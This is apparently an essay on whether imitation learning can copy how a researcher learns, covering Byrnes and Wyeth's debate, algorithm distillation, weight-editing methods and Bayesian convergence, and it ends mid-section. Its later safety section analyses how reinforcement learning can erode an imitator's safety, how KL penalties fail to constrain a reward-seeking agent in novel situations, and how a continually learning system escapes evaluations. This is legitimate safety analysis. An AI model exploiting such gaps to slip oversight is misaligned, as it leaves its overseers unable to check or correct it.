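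The toy was BigTrak, a programmable robot tank about 30 centimetres long with a keypad on top. A user enters up to sixteen instructions, such as "forward 5", "right 15" or "fire 2", then presses a key to run them. In the first study, twenty undergraduates with some programming experience spent about twenty minutes learning all the keys but one. The experimenters then pointed to the remaining key, RPT, and said that it took a number and could appear only once in a program. The students had 45 minutes to find out how it worked, and they had to think aloud. RPT followed by the number *N* makes the tank repeat its last *N* instructions once.

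Nineteen of the twenty found the rule, after 19.8 minutes and 18.2 programs on average. None began with the right kind of idea. Seventeen first assumed that *N* set how many times to repeat something, presumably because numbers work that way on the other keys. *N* actually selects which instructions the tank repeats, and the students who came to see it that way soon found the rule.

Whether an experiment helps them make the change depends on the program they choose. "Forward 1, RPT 1" moves the tank two feet, which fits all but one of the eight common hypotheses. "Forward 1, fire 1, right 15, RPT 2" is far more informative because the tank goes through the three instructions and then fires and turns once more, which only the correct hypothesis of the eight predicts. Programs of this sort have at least three instructions and an *N* greater than 1 but less than the number of instructions.

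Thirteen students, whom Dunbar and Klahr called Experimenters, discovered the role of *N* by running such a program and noticing what happened. They tested several versions of their first idea, found that none worked, and then tried changing *N* and the length of the program without stating any hypothesis. They ran an average of six experiments this way before finding the rule. The other seven, the Theorists, did not need such a program. They had seen the tank sometimes repeat one step and sometimes a whole program, reasoned that the amount repeated must vary, and searched their memories for a role that would let *N* control it.

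In the second study, Dunbar and Klahr asked ten other students to list every way the key might work before they touched it. Five listed the correct rule, so it is possible to think of the answer without an experiment. But the students proposed an average of 4.2 rules each, and they had to test them on the tank to find out which was right. All ten then solved the problem, in 6.2 minutes on average. The five who had not listed the rule found it only after running an experiment of the informative kind.

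These results show that two people can learn the same thing from the same device by different routes, so an emulation of one with the habits of the other would not learn it the way that person did. They are weaker evidence that each person has a fixed style. Each student solved only one problem, so we don't know whether a Theorist would have been a Theorist on the next one. The second study also suggests a simpler explanation. People may search their memories first and experiment when that fails, in which case the difference lies partly in what they know. A builder who copied a person's knowledge well might then reproduce some of their style without having to copy it separately.

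The third study gave the task to 22 children aged about 8 to 11, who had the same training on the keys and 45 hours of earlier programming lessons. Only two found the rule, though 14 said they were certain that they had. The children understood that they should run the tank and watch what it did. But they proposed different hypotheses from the adults, kept to their first kind of idea when it failed, and did not check new hypotheses against earlier results. The outcome therefore depended on both which hypotheses they considered and how they learned from evidence. The comparison is imperfect, since adults also know more about machines in general. Still, nearly all the children would have passed a test on the keys they had trained on, and their results would not have predicted how they did on the new key.

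### What a brain scan leaves out

Whatever makes a person a Theorist or an Experimenter must be somewhere in the brain, but a brain scan may not capture it. Even a map of the wiring that includes the strength of every synapse records the brain at a single moment. Learning depends on how those strengths change, and two synapses that look alike can change differently.

A simple rule shows the difficulty. Suppose that whenever one neuron fires just before another, the strength *w* of the synapse between them moves a fraction *η* of the way towards its maximum, which we set at 1:

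*w′* = *w* + *η*(1 − *w*)

If two synapses both have a strength of 0.5 on the day of the scan, but one has *η* = 0.1 and the other has *η* = 0.2, their strengths after five such pairings will be about 0.70 and 0.84. These numbers are invented, and real synapses are much more complicated. Many grow stronger or weaker depending on which of the two neurons fires first and on the gap of a few thousandths of a second between their firing. Chemicals such as dopamine, which the brain releases when something unexpected or rewarding happens, can alter the rule itself. A map of strengths leaves out *η*, the effect of timing and the effect of these chemicals.

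A more detailed scan might help, because the molecules at a synapse influence how it changes. If the scan identified them, the emulation's builders could infer the rule each synapse follows. They could also measure the rules in living tissue from other brains and assign one to each synapse according to the types of neuron it connects. That would probably produce an emulation that learns as people in general do, but it would miss whatever is peculiar to how one person learns.

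Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap asked for both these rules and an inventory of the brain's parts, but most progress since 2008 has been on the inventory. In the equation *s′* = *L*(*s*, *x*), a scan supplies the current state *s*, but many different rules *L* are compatible with the same *s*. To choose between them, a builder needs examples of how some input *x* changed the person's state from *s* to *s′*. The scanning methods that show single synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can use them to scan the same piece of brain before and after a lesson. The examples would have to come from recordings, made before the scan, of what the person said and did as she learned.

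## Can a model trained only to imitate people also learn as they do?

To use imitation learning, a builder could record the statistician's two years of work on the laboratory's question and train a model to predict each thing she wrote or did from everything that came before it. A good enough model would answer as she would have at any point in the recordings. It is much less clear that the model would also learn as she does, and so could carry on from where the recordings stop.

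In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a model trained only to imitate people could not learn as they do, writing that "you can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn". *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability. If someone explains a subject to a model in one conversation, it usually remembers nothing of this in the next. Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher whose plan for safe AI depends on imitating people, had already been arguing the opposite with Byrnes in a long online exchange.

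### The argument that imitation copies a snapshot

Byrnes takes his examples of continual learning from programs that teach themselves games. One of them, a deep Q-network, learned to play Atari games in 2013 by trial and error. Such a program has a rule for choosing its next move and another for changing its weights afterwards, so that later moves are better. It starts out playing at random, has no expert to copy, and improves for as long as it runs. Byrnes thinks that people learn in broadly the same way. No set of notes, he says, would let a 15-year-old do the work of the 35-year-old expert she might become. His argument goes as follows:

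1. When a person learns a subject over months or years, lasting parameters in her brain change, much as the game-playing program's weights do.
2. Engineers change an imitator's weights until it predicts the person well, and then freeze them. After that, only its context and its activations can vary. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes the context.
3. Activations in a frozen network can reproduce a few steps of another system's learning, but not millions of steps that build on one another.
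4. The only practical way to find out where millions of steps lead is to carry them out, using code written to change the weights.
5. A system that does this is learning by whatever rule is in that code, so it is no longer purely an imitator.

An imitator's training is easy to confuse with the learning it is trained to imitate. Suppose an imitator is trained on recordings of a deep Q-network going from random to expert play over a million steps. Training changes the imitator's weights, and by the end it may play as well as the network did. Byrnes asks what happens after that training stops, over another ten million moves in which the Q-network would have kept improving. He expects the imitator to stay at roughly the level it reached in training.

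Byrnes accepts that this is a practical limit, not a logical one. An ideal imitator that considered every possible computer program would eventually find the one the Q-network runs, and would then improve exactly as it does. But no computer can search that way. Real imitators are usually transformers, the type of network behind language models, and their training can only choose among what a fixed transformer can compute. He also says he is not claiming that language models are stupid or can never become superintelligent.

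Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But Byrnes thinks it cannot imitate the process that takes Joe from one to the other, at least not well enough to carry him through years of building a field that nobody has written about. He considers this fatal to Wyeth's plan, which involves repeatedly copying a system by imitation, because each copying step would lose the ability to learn.

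### Could an imitator take AlphaZero from 2500 to 3500?

To make the disagreement concrete, Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a program from 2017 that learns chess by playing against itself. It runs a neural network thousands of times to choose each move, and adjusts the network's weights after each game. It repeats this for tens of millions of games.

In the test, engineers train AlphaZero to an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and stop. They then train a transformer on records of AlphaZero's play at every stage from 0 to 2500. Finally they freeze the transformer and ask it to continue the improvement to 3500, without playing practice games or changing its weights. A 1,000-point gap is very large. Under the Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score is

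1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003

or about one point in every 300 games. Byrnes was sure that the transformer would fail.

Wyeth first agreed, thinking the test was about current methods. When Byrnes explained that he also meant future imitation learning, Wyeth said it would work, but the imitator would need a chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero played. Neither expects an imitator to gain 1,000 points without an enormous amount of practice. They disagree about whether a system that practises this much and improves could still be a product of imitation alone.

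The writer Gwern Branwen argued that Byrnes exaggerates how hard it is to put search inside a neural network. Any algorithm can be written out as a sequence of steps, he said, and language models produce sequences. In his example, the board game Go, a position takes 361 tokens for the points on the board and another 361 for estimates of how good each move is. A model with a context of 200,000 tokens therefore has room for about 200 positions, enough to look at the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each. The model could write these out, use them to correct its estimates for the original position, and then train itself to predict the corrected estimates.

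Byrnes replied that he did not particularly disagree. Branwen's scheme ends by changing the model's weights, which Byrnes says is essential. Byrnes had earlier written that the search would need to be in the program's source code. He now said his point was only that some system has to update the weights as the AI works, and that he did not mind which system did this.

Wyeth's deeper objection is to freezing the weights at all. People learn, so an imitation of a person that stops learning is a poor imitation, and a good enough one would have to learn too. If activations are not enough for this, he would let the imitator change its weights while it works, by a rule that it acquired through imitation. In the notation used for the statistician, the builders would write down a family of learning rules *L*φ, where φ is a set of adjustable settings, and then choose φ to minimise

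−Σ log *P*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*), where *sₜ*₊₁ = *L*φ(*sₜ*, *xₜ*)

Here *aₜ* is what she did at step *t*, and *P* is the probability the model gave that action. A setting of φ that makes the emulation learn too slowly or give up too early would score worse, because the emulation would predict her later actions badly.

Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, if the family contained something close to the person's own rule. He doubts that anyone can search such a family, because testing even one candidate rule means running a whole course of learning. Engineers mostly use such searches to tune a handful of settings. Ambitious searches cover about 100 bits, or 100 yes-or-no choices, which is far less information than the code for a learning algorithm contains.

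A shortage of examples may be just as serious a problem. A game-playing program can produce thousands of complete learning histories, but the statistician has learned algebraic geometry only once. Builders would have to fit most of *L*φ to data from other people and then adjust it to her using a few long episodes, so the result would probably learn like a typical researcher, with a little of her own way of learning.

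### How much learning fits into a context?

Language models learn something from their context without changing their weights. A model can often do an unfamiliar task correctly after seeing a few examples. A small calculation shows how this is possible and why it might be limited.

Suppose a learner has to find the rule *y* = 2*x* from two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). It guesses that *y* = *wx*, starts with *w* = 0, and corrects *w* by gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks:

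*w′* = *w* + *η* Σ (*yᵢ* − *wxᵢ*) *xᵢ*

With a step size *η* of 0.1, *w* goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, then to 1.75, halving the remaining error each time. After the first step, the learner's prediction for a new input *x* is *η* Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢx*). This is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how well its question matches the new one. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, computes almost exactly this kind of weighted sum, so one layer can carry out one learning step without changing its own weights. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers trained on simple problems behave much like this, and Byrnes cites their work as evidence that learning in context can imitate a small number of weight updates.

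In this construction, each additional step needs another layer. A network with 100 layers could do about 100 steps each time it processes its context, no matter how many examples the context contains. Byrnes therefore thinks future language models might match what a group of brilliant people could do in a minute, but not what they could do if shut in a building together for a century.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which engineers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a language model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's context. He predicts that the model would be unable to answer tricky questions that the books do not answer directly, or to take the subject any further. Nobody had run the experiment when he described it.

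His reason is that the subject's concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without knowing what a matrix is. To choose each word, a language model sends the context through its layers once, and nothing computed in the upper layers can flow back down to the lower ones. It would have to build up the whole chain of concepts in that one pass, then do it again for the next word. A student reading the same books changes as she reads, and after a few weeks a sentence that meant nothing to her makes sense. Byrnes adds that sending her notes back to herself on the first day would not help much, because she would still need weeks to understand them.

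Several people replied that models do not have to do everything in one pass. A model can write down its work so far, and its lower layers can use that text on the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words has gone through up to 100,000 steps in sequence. Byrnes answers that the model's own writing is just like more text from a textbook. If the model cannot follow the clear explanations already in books, he does not see why explanations it writes itself would be any better.

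A model's own explanations might be better because they could be suited to the model. One of Byrnes's critics suggested that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, could train a model to write explanations that its lower layers can easily use, and to try a different explanation when one fails. This might be messy and inefficient, but so was the original invention of linear algebra. Byrnes's concern about capacity is still reasonable, because a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, far less information than the thousands of numbers in the activations that produced it. Neither side has shown whether a model can learn a truly unfamiliar subject through such a narrow channel. The experiment with the missing linear algebra would be a good test.

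Language models are trained on algebraic geometry textbooks, so an emulation of the statistician built on such a model would probably know the subject before she did. That would make it an inaccurate copy of her as she started, but it would not stop it from working. The limit that Byrnes describes would matter later, when the emulation had to form ideas that are in no textbook and then build on them for months.

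### Teaching a network by showing it learners

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes the experiment that comes closest to copying a learning process. The researchers recorded programs as they learned simple tasks by trial and error, from their first attempts to expert performance. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these recordings from everything that came before it, as a language model predicts the next word.

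In one task, a program has 20 moves to find a goal it cannot see in a dark room of nine by nine squares, after which it returns to the centre and tries again. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for tasks of this type. They then froze the transformer's weights and tested it with new goals. It explored, found the goal, and did better in later attempts. It also learned in fewer moves than the programs it had copied, though those programs ended up slightly better. In a harder task, the program had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions. The transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of them and still came close to the best possible score.

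A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to explore or improve. Given a record of mediocre play, it kept playing at about that level, while the transformer trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal. The context had to be long enough to hold two to four attempts, because improvement is visible only across attempts. This matters for emulating a researcher by imitation, because published papers record only finished work. The version histories, meetings and running commentaries that *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research* would collect are closer to a learning history.

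Byrnes nevertheless thinks that this line of work does not distinguish between learning things from the teacher and learning how to learn. He compares it to watching a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game boss. If you then win in five minutes, you have learned from your friend how to beat that boss, but not how to work out such things yourself.

The criticism fits the dark room well. Searching the squares and then returning to wherever the reward appeared solves every version of the task, and the recordings showed that strategy many times. Laskin and colleagues also ran each program until it had mastered its task, so the transformer never had to go beyond the best play in its training data. Byrnes would prefer to cut the recordings short while the programs were still improving, and see whether the transformer kept improving past that point. This is a smaller version of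 his AlphaZero test, and he knew of no result in this line of research that passes it.

Other evidence suggests that a transformer can copy a learning rule, at least a simple one. Laskin and colleagues also used a game with ten options, each with an unknown chance of paying out. Their teacher was a method that, in a common version, chooses the option with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

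where *t* is the number of choices made and *n* is how often the learner has tried that option. The second term favours options that it has rarely tried. During training the good options were nearly always the odd-numbered ones, and in the test they were nearly always even-numbered. The transformer did almost as well as its teacher, so it had not simply memorised where the payouts were. One participant in the debate about Byrnes's argument reported an informal version of the cut-off experiment with the same teacher. A small network trained on sequences of 50 choices went on learning sensibly up to the hundredth.

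Unlike the statistician's way of learning, that rule can be written on one line. These experiments show that a model can acquire a way of learning through imitation if it is simple and there are many examples. They leave open whether a model can acquire a person's way of learning, which changes her concepts and standards as well as her estimates.

### Moving what a model has read into its weights

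If context is too small to hold what an emulation learns, the obvious alternative is to store it in the weights. The usual method is to train the model further, which is slow and can damage its existing knowledge. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network that reads a document once and produces a change to the language model's weights in less than a second. The change is a LoRA, which adjusts a large table of weights *W* by adding the scaled product of two thin tables, *W′* = *W* + *αBA*. If *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, thin tables of width 8 can adjust its four million numbers using only 32,000.

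The method was tested on a small language model with two billion parameters. On one standard reading test, without the passage, the adjusted model scored 82.5 per cent of what the original model scored with it. Ordinary methods of training the passage into the weights took between 40 seconds and several minutes, and gave worse results unless they trained on the test question itself. The method could also store a four-digit number hidden in a document of up to 40,000 tokens, though its training documents for that task were no longer than 256 tokens.

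*Internalizer* (2026) applied the same idea to a model with 284 billion parameters. After reading an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens once, the adjusted model correctly predicted 84.9 per cent of the document's tokens, about 22 percentage points more than the unadjusted model.

These are impressive results, but they mostly measure whether the model can recall a text. Byrnes called this kind of work cool but said it was not what he meant by continual learning. Charakorn and colleagues' training method gives a more specific reason for doubt. They train the second network *H* so that a model with weights *θ* + *H*(*c*) and no document answers as the original model does with the document *c* in its context. If this worked perfectly, the adjusted model would behave as though the document were in its context. So if the original model could not understand a linear algebra textbook in its context,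 the adjusted model would not understand it either. This need not apply to every way of changing weights. Training on exercises, or on what the model finds out by trial and error, might put more into the weights than was in the context.

Two 2026 studies directly compare learning from notes with learning through weight changes. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave models a stream of 200 puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to apply a hidden rule to a grid of coloured squares, and it is penalised for every wrong answer and every worked example it requests. The stream's 25 rules recurred with new grids. The researchers then froze the models and tested them on new grids for those rules and on 100 unseen rules. The table shows how much Qwen3.5-9B reduced its penalty compared with the same model starting afresh each time.

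| What the model kept between puzzles | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Notes from a stronger model, with expert instructions for both | 34% | Nothing measurable |
| A checked program for each rule | 65% | 3%, within the margin of error |
| Weights trained to imitate the stronger model | 57% | 29% |

The notes often failed for mundane reasons. One model wrote down the rule for every puzzle, but its software showed it only a few entries at a time, and the right entry appeared on 40 of 154 occasions. With expert instructions on what to save, the stronger model did well on familiar rules. But none of the systems that relied on notes or programs got measurably better at puzzles of a new kind. Only the system that changed its weights improved, solving about 50 of the 100 unseen puzzles, compared with at most 26 before training.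 Some of this improvement came from learning to use the software properly.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests eight methods on one model and reaches a similar but more qualified conclusion. Methods that rewrite the model's instructions adapted quickly, but one of them lost nearly all of a large gain on financial questions after moving on to biology. Only a method that trains the weights while keeping the model close to its own earlier answers finished all three subjects at or above its starting level. But when the model's actions changed the situation it was working in, a written playbook and weight changes both helped.

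Both studies used small models, and stronger ones may make better use of notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that memory files are already improving with each generation of models and will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes the field moving from weight changes towards memory and libraries of skills. These methods may well be enough for keeping track of a project. But Byrnes's claim is about learning new ways to think, and on that the two studies support his view that weights are important.

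Lenton and colleagues' study also gives Wyeth some support, because the weight changes that worked in it came from imitation. But the model was imitating a stronger one that had been given expert instructions and could already solve most of the puzzles. An emulation of the statistician would have nobody to imitate once it reached the unsolved part of her problem, so any further improvement would have to come from the problem itself.

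### New mathematics and what it shows

Byrnes offered some evidence from practice for his view that language models cannot go beyond the concepts in their training data. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on that data. People doing very original work reported that models became confused and fell back on familiar ideas. He said mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks.

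The last of these is much less plausible now. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many linked constraints, and it implies that for many practical problems no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate solutions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A system that could only recombine familiar ideas would be unlikely to produce a construction that seemed completely new to her.

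A weaker form of Byrnes's view survives. He was thinking of whole new fields, in which each idea depends on others that did not exist a few years earlier, whereas a new construction can be original while using the field's existing concepts. Mathematics also suits AI systems unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof. When someone pointed him to an earlier system that seemed to make progress as mathematicians do, Byrnes replied that it had relied on such a checker, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. A researcher deciding, as the statistician did, whether a question needs restating has no such checker.

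The proof also provides little evidence about imitation alone. The leading language models are trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning, as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues pointed out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025). Their success in mathematics is therefore evidence about what the two kinds of training can do together. Byrnes leaves open how much of today's models' ability comes from each, though he suspects that most of it comes from imitation.

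The distinction matters a great deal to someone who chose imitation because it seemed safe, but hardly at all to a builder who only wants results.

### Adding a second way of learning

Wyeth's plan relied on the claim that imitation is safe, which Cohen and Hutter defend. They answer six arguments that a system trained to be indistinguishable from humans might still become dangerous. Most of these arguments suppose that some part of the imitator develops its own goals. In one, the part that decides what the imitator should pay attention to realises that it could make better predictions if it controlled the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only seen its choices affect the calculation it belongs to. The simplest explanation is that they affect nothing else, they argue, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

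Their conclusion applies only to imitators. They contrast these with reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planning systems, which are trained to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible, and they want regulators to restrict the spread of such systems. Critics have questioned the conclusion even for imitators. One objected that nobody has seen what a person would do after suddenly gaining power over everyone else, so a faithful imitation might not be reassuring in that situation.

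Byrnes's objection does not require the safety claim to be false. If pure imitation cannot supply continual learning, a builder can leave the emulation frozen and keep the argument for its safety, but the emulation will probably stall on a hard problem. The builder can instead add a second learning process to restore that ability, but then the safety argument no longer applies because the system is not a pure imitator. His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man by imitating people who were always kind to the ghosts. If its designers then let it keep improving with the score as its reward, it will soon stop being kind to them.

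The second process may also undermine Cohen and Hutter's replies to the six arguments. An emulated researcher that proposes experiments, sees the results and changes its weights in response has plenty of evidence that its choices affect the world, so the simple explanation their reply depends on would no longer fit its experience.

A compromise is to allow reinforcement learning but penalise the system for straying from the imitator. The penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of surprise that Murdock and colleagues applied to Darwin's reading. For a system that always takes one particular action, it equals log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the imitator would have taken that action. If the real person would take some harmful action once in a billion times, the penalty for taking it is about 30 bits with a perfect imitator. In a situation unlike anything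 in the recordings, a well-calibrated imitator's predictions must be less certain. If it gives the same action a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty falls to less than 7 bits, and a large enough reward will outweigh it.

The numbers are invented, but Cohen and colleagues show that a penalty of this kind does not reliably control an advanced agent when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, one that assigns probabilities to the possible explanations of its data. Emulated researchers would often run into this problem, because working on an unsolved question regularly puts them in situations that the people they imitate never faced.

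Wyeth's own solution is to train the system only to imitate, and to have it imitate how the person learns as well. If this worked, the emulation's values would change only as the person's would have. That would preserve most of the safety argument, but the result would depend on how accurately the builders had copied her learning rule, because small errors in it can build up over a long run. Nobody has yet copied even AlphaZero's learning rule in this way.

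An emulation that keeps learning is also harder to check. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many existing methods of evaluating and aligning models assume that the model doesn't change. If builders question an emulation carefully before it starts work, their findings apply to the weights it has that day, which will be different six months later.

They could avoid all of this by letting only the statistician learn. They would keep recording her as she worked and retrain the emulation on the new recordings every few months, keeping it frozen in between. The emulation would stay close to her but could not get far ahead of her on the problem, so it would be of little use to a laboratory that wanted the answer sooner than she could find it.

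## In theory, does the starting person determine the answer they reach?

No emulation will copy a researcher's starting state perfectly. If the evidence she encounters would correct the errors, a rough copy could reach her conclusions, and so could someone quite unlike her. If her starting state determines her conclusions, small copying errors could matter a great deal, and so could the choice of whom to copy. Bayesian theory, the standard mathematical account of how beliefs should respond to evidence, contains a strong argument that the starting state stops mattering in the long run, but research often fails to meet the argument's conditions.

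### How evidence can wash out the start

A Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and changes it only when evidence arrives. For two rival hypotheses A and B, the rule is

new odds on A = old odds on A × (probability of the evidence if A is true) / (probability of the evidence if B is true)

A result that is three times as probable under A as under B triples the odds on A, whatever they were before.

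Suppose two researchers are about to test the same method. The sceptic expects it to succeed 20 per cent of the time and the optimist expects 80 per cent. Neither is sure. The sceptic reasons as though she had already seen two successes and eight failures, and the optimist as though she had seen eight successes and two failures. Statisticians write these opinions as Beta(2, 8) and Beta(8, 2). Someone who starts with Beta(*a*, *b*) and then sees *k* successes in *n* trials estimates the success rate as

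(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Now suppose the method succeeds in 60 per cent of trials and both researchers see all the results.

| Trials | Sceptic's estimate | Optimist's estimate | Probability the optimist gave to these results, divided by the sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.596 | 0.602 | 11.1 |

The gap between the estimates is 6/(*n* + 10) whatever the results, so it shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The last column shows how much better the optimist did at predicting the record. Her lead levels off at about 11.4 because the two end up making nearly the same forecasts.

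The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result of this kind in 1962, the merging-of-opinions theorem. Suppose two people see the same endless series of observations and update by the Bayesian rule. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities they give at the start to everything that might happen in the series. Suppose also that *P* gives zero probability to anything that *Q* gives zero probability, a condition called absolute continuity. After *n* observations, let *dₙ* be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event. Then the first person gives probability 1 to *dₙ* shrinking to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both people do.

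The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio in the last column of the table. If the two people kept making different forecasts forever, one of them would keep predicting better and the ratio would never settle. Absolute continuity guarantees that the ratio settles at a number above zero, so their forecasts must converge.

The theorem doesn't cover a method with a success rate of exactly 0.6, as in the example, for a reason QuantEcon points out. Both researchers spread their probability smoothly over all possible success rates, so each gives zero probability to that exact rate. They still come to agree, but by a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. With enough data, each researcher's opinion becomes a narrow bell curve centred on the observed success rate, and the prior hardly affects it.

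Many Bayesians have relied on results like these to answer the common complaint that science is only opinion if everyone may start with whatever probabilities they like. Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, describe the usual reply that the subjectivity is temporary. The philosopher Charles Peirce had asked for a method by which "the ultimate conclusion of every man shall be the same", and merging seems to provide one. An emulation with somewhat wrong beliefs would then still end up agreeing with its original, provided that both saw the same evidence for long enough.

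### What a researcher has already ruled out

*The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) sums up the theorem as applying to rational people who are "not too opinionated". This condition matters because Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence, so odds of zero stay at zero. In QuantEcon's example, one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and another is certain that the figure is 75 per cent, so neither changes their belief however many flips they watch.

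A researcher assigns no probability to a possibility she has never thought of, and the consequences can be worse than disagreement. Suppose she thinks a method's success rate must be either 30 or 75 per cent, perhaps because the only two theories she knows predict these figures. The true rate is 60 per cent. After 60 successes in 100 trials, the odds in favour of 75 per cent over 30 per cent have grown by a factor of nearly a million. She becomes almost certain of a false answer because it is closer to the true rate than the only alternative she considered.

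Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality does not require people to meet the theorem's condition. When there are uncountably many possibilities, everyone has to give zero probability to some of them, and no rule determines which. The condition also has little to do with how far apart two people's probabilities are. It can hold when one person gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, but it fails when one gives it 0.000001 and the other gives it zero.

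This makes it hard to check an emulation by interviewing it. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a one-in-a-million chance and her emulation gives it zero. Both would tell the interviewer that the idea is hopeless. If each new result is twice as probable when the idea is true as when it is false, the researcher will think the idea about as likely as not after 20 results (2²⁰ is about a million), but the emulation will keep giving it zero however many results come in.

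One could answer that researchers in the same field assign zero probability to the same possibilities, since agreeing on what is not worth considering is part of what makes them a field. Nielsen and Stewart object that this makes the condition true by definition and gives no evidence that real groups meet it. Shaffer (2008), in *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology*, argues that beliefs within real scientific communities vary too much for the convergence defence to work. An emulation and the researcher it copies might come closer to meeting the condition than two colleagues do, because the builders are trying to copy her own beliefs and not just those of her field.

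### Too little evidence, in the wrong order

Merging also takes time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard worry that it might take too long. Suppose a laboratory will adopt the method only if its estimated success rate is above 58 per cent. After seeing the same 100 trials, the sceptic would reject it and the optimist would adopt it. They would need about 190 trials to reach the same decision, and many research questions never produce that many comparable results. QuantEcon simulated a similar pair of people watching a coin. The largest difference between their probabilities for any event began at 0.99 and was still 0.23 after 600 tosses.

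In the short run, shared evidence can even increase disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart show this with a coin, but the same thing can happen in a laboratory. Two researchers each give a theory a 50 per cent chance. They have an instrument that should read positive if the theory is true. One is 90 per cent sure that it is wired correctly, and the other is 90 per cent sure that it is wired backwards. It reads positive, so the first researcher now gives the theory a 90 per cent chance and the second gives it 10 per cent. Neither has made a mistake. They could resolve the dispute by inspecting the wiring, unless one of them started out completely certain about it, in which case they would disagree permanently.

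The order of the evidence should not matter to a strict Bayesian with a fixed list of hypotheses, because multiplication gives the same answer in any order. Six successes and four failures take the sceptic to 0.40 however they are arranged. Order can matter a lot to a simpler learner, such as one that starts with an estimate of 0.5 and moves it a fifth of the way towards 1 after each success and towards 0 after each failure. This learner ends at 0.36 if the six successes come first and at 0.79 if the four failures do. Its starting estimate soon has little influence, but the most recent results have a strong one.

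Order can also matter when evidence is uncertain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases in which an experience makes someone more confident of something but not certain. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample by Jonathan Weisberg. Someone sees a jelly bean that looks red and becomes more confident that it is red. If she then learns that the lighting is deceptive, she ought to become less confident again. But before she looked, learning about the lighting would not have changed her confidence about the bean's colour, and Jeffrey's rule preserves that independence after she has looked. A learner who followed the rule would therefore distrust her eyes if she heard about the lighting before looking, but would stay just as confident if she heard about it afterwards. She needs to remember why she believes the bean is red, not only how strongly she believes it. Likewise, a copy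 of a researcher that had all her degrees of confidence but not her reasons for them could go wrong the first time one of those reasons failed.

### Questions the evidence does not decide

The version of the theorem that Nielsen and Stewart use covers cases where the evidence eventually settles every question of interest. The statistician's problem was different because many settings of the laboratory's model gave the same predictions. Suppose a model predicts *y* = *a* × *b* × *x*. Enough data would show that *a* × *b* is 6, but no data could distinguish *a* = 1, *b* = 6 from *a* = 2, *b* = 3. Every observation is equally probable under both pairs, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1. A researcher who begins by favouring the second pair at 4 to 1 will still favour it at 4 to 1 after a million observations, and a colleague who favours the first pair will also keep their original odds.

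These two would still agree on every forecast, which is all the theorem guarantees, so anyone who only wants forecasts can ignore their remaining disagreement. That disagreement matters if the question is about the settings themselves, as the laboratory's was, or about how to act in some future use, not yet observed, where the two settings would give different results. In Bayesian terms, the statistician finally concluded that part of the answer had to come from the laboratory's starting beliefs.

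A researcher's own choices can keep her from seeing evidence that would decide the question. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price *p*, customers buy with probability 1.4 − 0.9*p* under one and 0.8 − 0.3*p* under the other. At a price of 1, both formulas give 0.5, so a seller who always charges 1 keeps her original belief however many customers she sees. At a price of 0.5, the formulas give 0.95 and 0.65, so she would soon learn which is correct.

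### When people choose their own evidence

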